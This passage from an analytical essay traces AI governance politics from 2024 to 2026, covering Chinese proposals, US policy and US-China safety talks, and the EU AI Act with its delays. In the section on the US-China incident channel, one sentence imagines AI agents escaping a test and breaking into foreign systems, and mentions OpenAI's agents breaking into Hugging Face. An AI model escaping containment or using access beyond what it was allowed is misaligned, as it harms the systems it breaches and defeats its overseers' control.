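Li kept returning to the subject, usually in Shanghai. On 4 July 2024 he opened the World AI Conference there, which now included a high-level meeting on AI governance. He emphasized how deeply AI is changing the way people work and live, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). When Schwab raised the question again at Davos in January 2025, Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a fast car whose driver can't confidently accelerate without working brakes, according to Cao's *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (2025). Ding's comparison makes safety a condition of developing AI faster, but it doesn't suggest that any kind of AI development should be off limits, as a red line would.

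At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation to promote open and inclusive development, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports his warning that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Brazil among them, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. Li had asked in Davos for a world without camps. Officials in Washington could easily see these signatories as the beginnings of a camp, although Brazil's signature makes that label harder to apply.

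Xi gave the opening speech at that year's conference and said more than Li had about how to keep AI "always under human control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. A government can at least build these, and they suggest he was thinking of AI systems going wrong after release as well as people misusing them. Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is the same complaint Li made about containment.

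A month earlier, Li had spoken at the Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China. He warned, this time in his speech, of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", and of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Star's *Li* (2026). The warning is stronger than anything in his 2024 answer, but "losing control of technology" could just as easily describe governments regulating too slowly as an AI system that nobody can stop.

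In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but exempt technology already public through open-source releases. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. Sullivan had defended the American rules in much the same way. The Chinese draft is milder towards foreign users, who could still use the models through websites and apps, but it is hard to reconcile with Li's call in 2024 to break down barriers to the flow of innovation.

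### The United States since Davos

American policy changed far more than Chinese policy because the government changed. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its instruction to make developers report their safety tests to the government. His administration treated regulation mainly as a threat to America's lead. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The American votes against the UN's scientific panel and the Russian draft in 2026 fit that position. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

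At home, the administration moved back towards oversight in 2026. On 29 September, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only machines cleverer than people. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Biden's order had not required outside auditors, but it had legal force, which the accord lacks.

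Chip policy became less predictable. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue going to the US Treasury. That was hard to reconcile with Sullivan's argument, since sharing the revenue doesn't make the chips less useful to a weapons laboratory. By November 2026 Washington had changed direction again, tightening restrictions on advanced AI chips just before Trump met Xi, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

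### The talks of 2026

Trump's government rejected global rules, but at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 it agreed to new AI safety talks with China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted that there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He planned to take American "best practices" and values and "roll those out to the world", whereas Li had asked for shared governance.

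Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations. This setting helps because trade officials meet often and both governments want those meetings to continue. But the governments could bargain over AI safety to win concessions on tariffs or chips, or the AI talks could stop whenever a trade dispute flares up.

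During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". The channel is probably more valuable than the regular dialogue. If AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent that if the company had noticed the break-in and told the US government, and if the Chinese believed the message.

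Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". His language was very close to Li's. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

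Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Their dispute over chips and export controls continued, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

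The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. In the wording of AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because the officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would count as involved.

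## What did European leaders want after the AI Act deal?

Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act five weeks before Davos, but the ambassadors of the EU's member states did not approve the final text until 2 February 2024. The European Parliament approved it in March and national ministers in May. When Ursula von der Leyen, Pedro Sánchez and Emmanuel Macron spoke in mid-January, a few large countries could still have blocked the law, and Macron's government had not yet promised to support it.

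### What the Act regulates

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal focused more on uses of AI than on the technology itself. The Commission's explanatory page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The law bans some uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, count as high-risk. Companies may sell software for these uses, but they must manage its risks, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it. The main duty for limited-risk uses is openness, so a chatbot's users must know they are talking to a machine. Most other uses face no new rules.

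This scheme didn't suit ChatGPT, which came out the year after the proposal. The same model can help a pupil with homework or screen job applicants, so it has no single use to classify. Parliament and the member states therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Every developer of such a model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test for "systemic" risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes that a model falls under these stricter rules if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

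### Von der Leyen's case for the Act

Von der Leyen raised AI while discussing disinformation, which she called the Forum's "number one concern". Her answer was the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes large internet platforms responsible for the content they promote. She said this mattered even more in the era of generative AI. She then noted that the Forum's survey also ranked AI among the top risks of the next decade, but she didn't discuss what those risks were. She next called AI "a very significant opportunity, if used in a responsible way".

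The rest was mostly about competition. She said the "global race" had begun, first movers would win and "Europe must up its game". She thought Europe had two advantages. It had nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience, a greater concentration than in the United States or China, and its industrial data was of "unrivalled quality". She promised start-ups shared data, material in all EU languages, and access to Europe's public supercomputers to train large models. Eight days later the Commission published a package of measures along these lines.

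She compared the supercomputer offer to what Microsoft was doing for ChatGPT, which overstated what Europe was providing. Microsoft had built machines specifically for OpenAI, while European start-ups would share supercomputers with scientists who needed them for climate models and drug research. Shared access helps a small company get started, but it is unlikely to be enough for one that wants to compete with OpenAI.

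Von der Leyen argued that the AI Act "builds trust by looking at high-risk cases" and so frees companies to innovate in all other fields. This is plausible, since a hospital may buy AI software sooner if it knows somebody has checked it. But the maker of high-risk software pays for the checks itself, while the trust they create may benefit the whole industry, so that company can still lose out. She offered no evidence that the gain would exceed the cost.

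Her only example of high risk was real-time biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a police database. This was an odd choice because the Act goes further and bans police from using it in public, with a few exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped child. She did not mention hiring or lending software, which would have concerned far more of the companies in her audience. She also left out the chapter on general-purpose models, the newest and most disputed part of the law.

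Von der Leyen's remarks were prepared. The Forum's transcript of her speech differs from the Commission's text, *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum* (2024), only in details such as a repeated "huge".

### The extinction warning of September 2023

Four months earlier, she had sounded much more worried. In her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen (2023) told members not to underestimate AI's "very real threats". She read out a warning signed by hundreds of AI developers and academics: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She added that AI was moving faster than its own developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She proposed a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and minimum global standards for safe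 and ethical use. Her Davos speech did not mention the warning, the panel or the standards.

The most likely explanation is that she wanted different things from the two audiences. In September the Act was still under negotiation, with the next round due on 2 October, according to Mangin of the news service Agence Europe. A warning of extinction gave negotiators a good reason to hurry. By January she had her deal, and her audience was deciding where to invest.

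Politics at home probably had the same effect. France, Germany and Italy had spent the autumn arguing that the Act could hurt European AI companies, and The Swiss Times' *Europe fears losing touch with artificial intelligence* (2024) expressed a common worry at Davos in its headline. The Forum's survey, around which she built the speech, explains less. It accounts for the emphasis on disinformation, but it also gave her an easy opportunity to discuss the dangers of AI, which she didn't take.

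The speeches differed mainly in what she left out of the later one, and there is little sign that she had changed her mind about the danger itself. She had quoted other people's warning without giving her own estimate of the risk. In November she went to the Bletchley Park summit, where the EU signed a declaration acknowledging possible catastrophic harm. Her enthusiasm for AI was not new either, since the September speech had already called the Act "pro-innovation" and announced the supercomputer plan.

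### Sánchez on rights and "Silicon Valley gurus"

Pedro Sánchez gave AI more prominence than von der Leyen did. In his Davos address, he named three global challenges: the survival of the international order, AI governance, and the prosperity of the middle and working classes. He asked the audience to imagine a 2030 in which the world had failed to govern AI properly and the technology had deepened inequality and "expelled millions of people from the labor market".

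He based much of his case on public opinion. He said polls showed that most citizens expected AI to destroy their jobs, widen the gap between rich and poor and lower their standard of living. He thought politicians should listen to them and pay less attention to "the empty promises of some Silicon Valley gurus". He then said that "the danger is real", but polls are poor evidence of what AI will do to employment. They can show that people are afraid, and a democratic government has reason to respond to that fear.

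Sánchez wanted a "global governance of digitalization" that would put citizens' fundamental rights "above the interests of states and corporations". It would deal with cyber threats, deepfakes and online lies, and keep AI systems from repeating old discrimination, while still encouraging investment. He offered the AI Act as the model and said the EU had "recently approved" it under Spain's presidency of the Council, the body of national ministers. The EU had not yet approved it, though Spanish officials had led the negotiations for the member states. The Act only partly fits his description, because it binds companies and many public authorities but exempts military and national security uses.

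In his best-known line, Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said that people who had learned not to believe in the market's invisible hand could not now "profess blind faith in the invisible hand of Artificial Intelligence". He said he trusted only hands of "flesh and bone". But he also asked the audience not to take him for a Luddite, and boasted of a plan worth more than €12.5 billion for making semiconductors and of a new supercomputer among the world's ten most powerful. La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain attends the World Economic Forum* (2024), his office's account of the day, records meetings with the heads of Intel and Cisco about the chip plan. It also reports that he called for global "regulation" of AI, a firmer word than "governance", which he used in the speech.

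### Macron on sovereignty, and the dispute over foundation models

Macron worried more about Europe depending on other countries for AI than about AI doing harm. He called for greater sovereignty in essential technologies, including AI, quantum computing and semiconductors, according to the World Economic Forum's *Macron Advocates for a ‘Sovereign’ Europe, Stresses Defence and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2024). Sovereignty, to him, meant not relying too heavily on any one region for critical goods, while keeping foreign partners. He wanted to pay for this with more public investment, perhaps through joint European borrowing, and with private savings that a more integrated capital market would direct to the right sectors. He said of investment, "More in climate, more in AI we must" (Cingari, *Macron at Davos*, 2024).

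The Forum's summary also says that Europe should focus "more on investment and less on regulation". It applies this to the economy as a whole, not to the AI Act specifically. Bion, in *Emmanuel Macron in favour of new “Eurobonds” to stimulate investment*, connects the point about regulation with climate policy, because Europe could not reach carbon neutrality through regulation while investing less than its rivals.

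Macron had been blunter about the Act a month earlier. Three days after the December deal, he said in Toulouse that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. His government had tried to prevent part of that deal. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and to publish basic information about each model.

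The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people used a model, so the law should regulate uses, not the technology. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were far smaller than their American rivals and less able to pay for compliance. Many members of the European Parliament shared the main objection to this position, which was that a company building a hiring tool on somebody else's model can't correct the model's flaws. If the model's developer had no binding duties, the burden would fall on its customers, many of them smaller than Mistral.

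The December compromise made the duties binding, but only the most capable models faced the strict ones, and developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied. Germany and Italy accepted this before France, which agreed on 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. France asked officials to apply the rules without exposing trade secrets or overburdening companies. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed several members of Parliament, because they had heard all autumn that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology companies.

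### The Paris summit and the money

Macron hosted the third AI summit in the series begun at Bletchley Park in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* notes that earlier summits had focused on safety. This one was largely about investment. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres. He advertised the country's spare nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug" and promised to approve projects as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the risks.

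Press reports made one of Macron's promises sound narrower than it was. Gulf Times opened its article with a sentence about cutting AI regulation, then quoted him as saying that Europe would simplify and had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". In the full text, he was talking about permits, clinical trials and authorisations "in all the different sectors". He clearly meant to include AI rules, since he had just called for a European AI strategy that would simplify regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made a similar promise at the summit.

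The day after Macron's speech, von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. It included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. This went well beyond the supercomputer time she had offered at Davos. She described the gigafactories as a public-private partnership and compared the plan to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together.

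### Delays to the high-risk rules

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), but its rules apply in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a wider set of changes to digital law. The European Parliament approved the AI changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council gave final approval on 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

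| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, including real-time biometric identification by police in public places | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or images of child abuse | 2 December 2026 | New in 2026 |
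| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and loans | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The official reason for the delay is that most of the EU's technical standards for high-risk systems don't exist yet. A company that follows the standards can presume that its system meets the law. Without the delay, companies would have had to guess what inspectors would accept. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

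Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, told Euronews (2025) that the strategy was to "deregulate to accelerate" and that consumers would suffer for it, for instance if they were refused a loan because of a biased model. Laws against discrimination still cover such a lender, but bias is harder to prove while the lender has no duty under the Act to document its system. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU has only postponed the problem. Both criticisms can be right, because a delay leaves people without the Act's protections for longer and doesn't make the eventual rules any cheaper to follow.

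The amendment loosened the law but also expanded the enforcement powers of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Parliament and the member states added the ban on sexual images after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

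### Which way EU policy moved

EU policy has moved furthest towards Macron's position. The Commission is raising far more money for computing than it planned in January 2024, and it has presented ten packages to simplify EU law since February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026), a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. Macron still wanted more when he returned to Davos in January 2026. In *Davos 2026* (Macron, 2026), he named AI among the sectors where Europe had to simplify, and he was also ready to drop recent regulations that put Europe out of step with the rest of the world.

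Von der Leyen could follow him and remain enthusiastic about technology, but the delay is hard to reconcile with her argument for the Act. She had told investors that rules for high-risk uses would help companies by building trust. If she was right, postponing those rules until December 2027 also delays that benefit. The Commission has in effect treated the rules as a burden, at least until the standards are ready.

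Sánchez has had the least success. In a January 2025 speech, he accused a Silicon Valley "technocast" of using its power over social networks for political control (La Moncloa, 2025). At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again asked for a coordinated international framework and added AI's environmental impact to his concerns, according to El Cronista. No binding framework of this kind exists. The new ban on sexual images, which was prompted by a scandal, does match his demand at Davos for action on deepfakes and child safety.

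The EU has moved towards Macron's position, with the rules for general-purpose models as the main exception. In November 2023 France wanted binding law for uses of AI and voluntary codes for models. Three years later the EU has binding duties for models, while most of its rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply. The code of practice that helps developers meet those duties lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. This makes the model rules the part of the Act closest to the warning von der Leyen had read to Parliament, though she did not mention them at Davos.

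Europe is still far from sovereignty, Macron's larger aim. No European company makes AI training chips that can compete with Nvidia's, so the gigafactories will probably run mostly on American chips.
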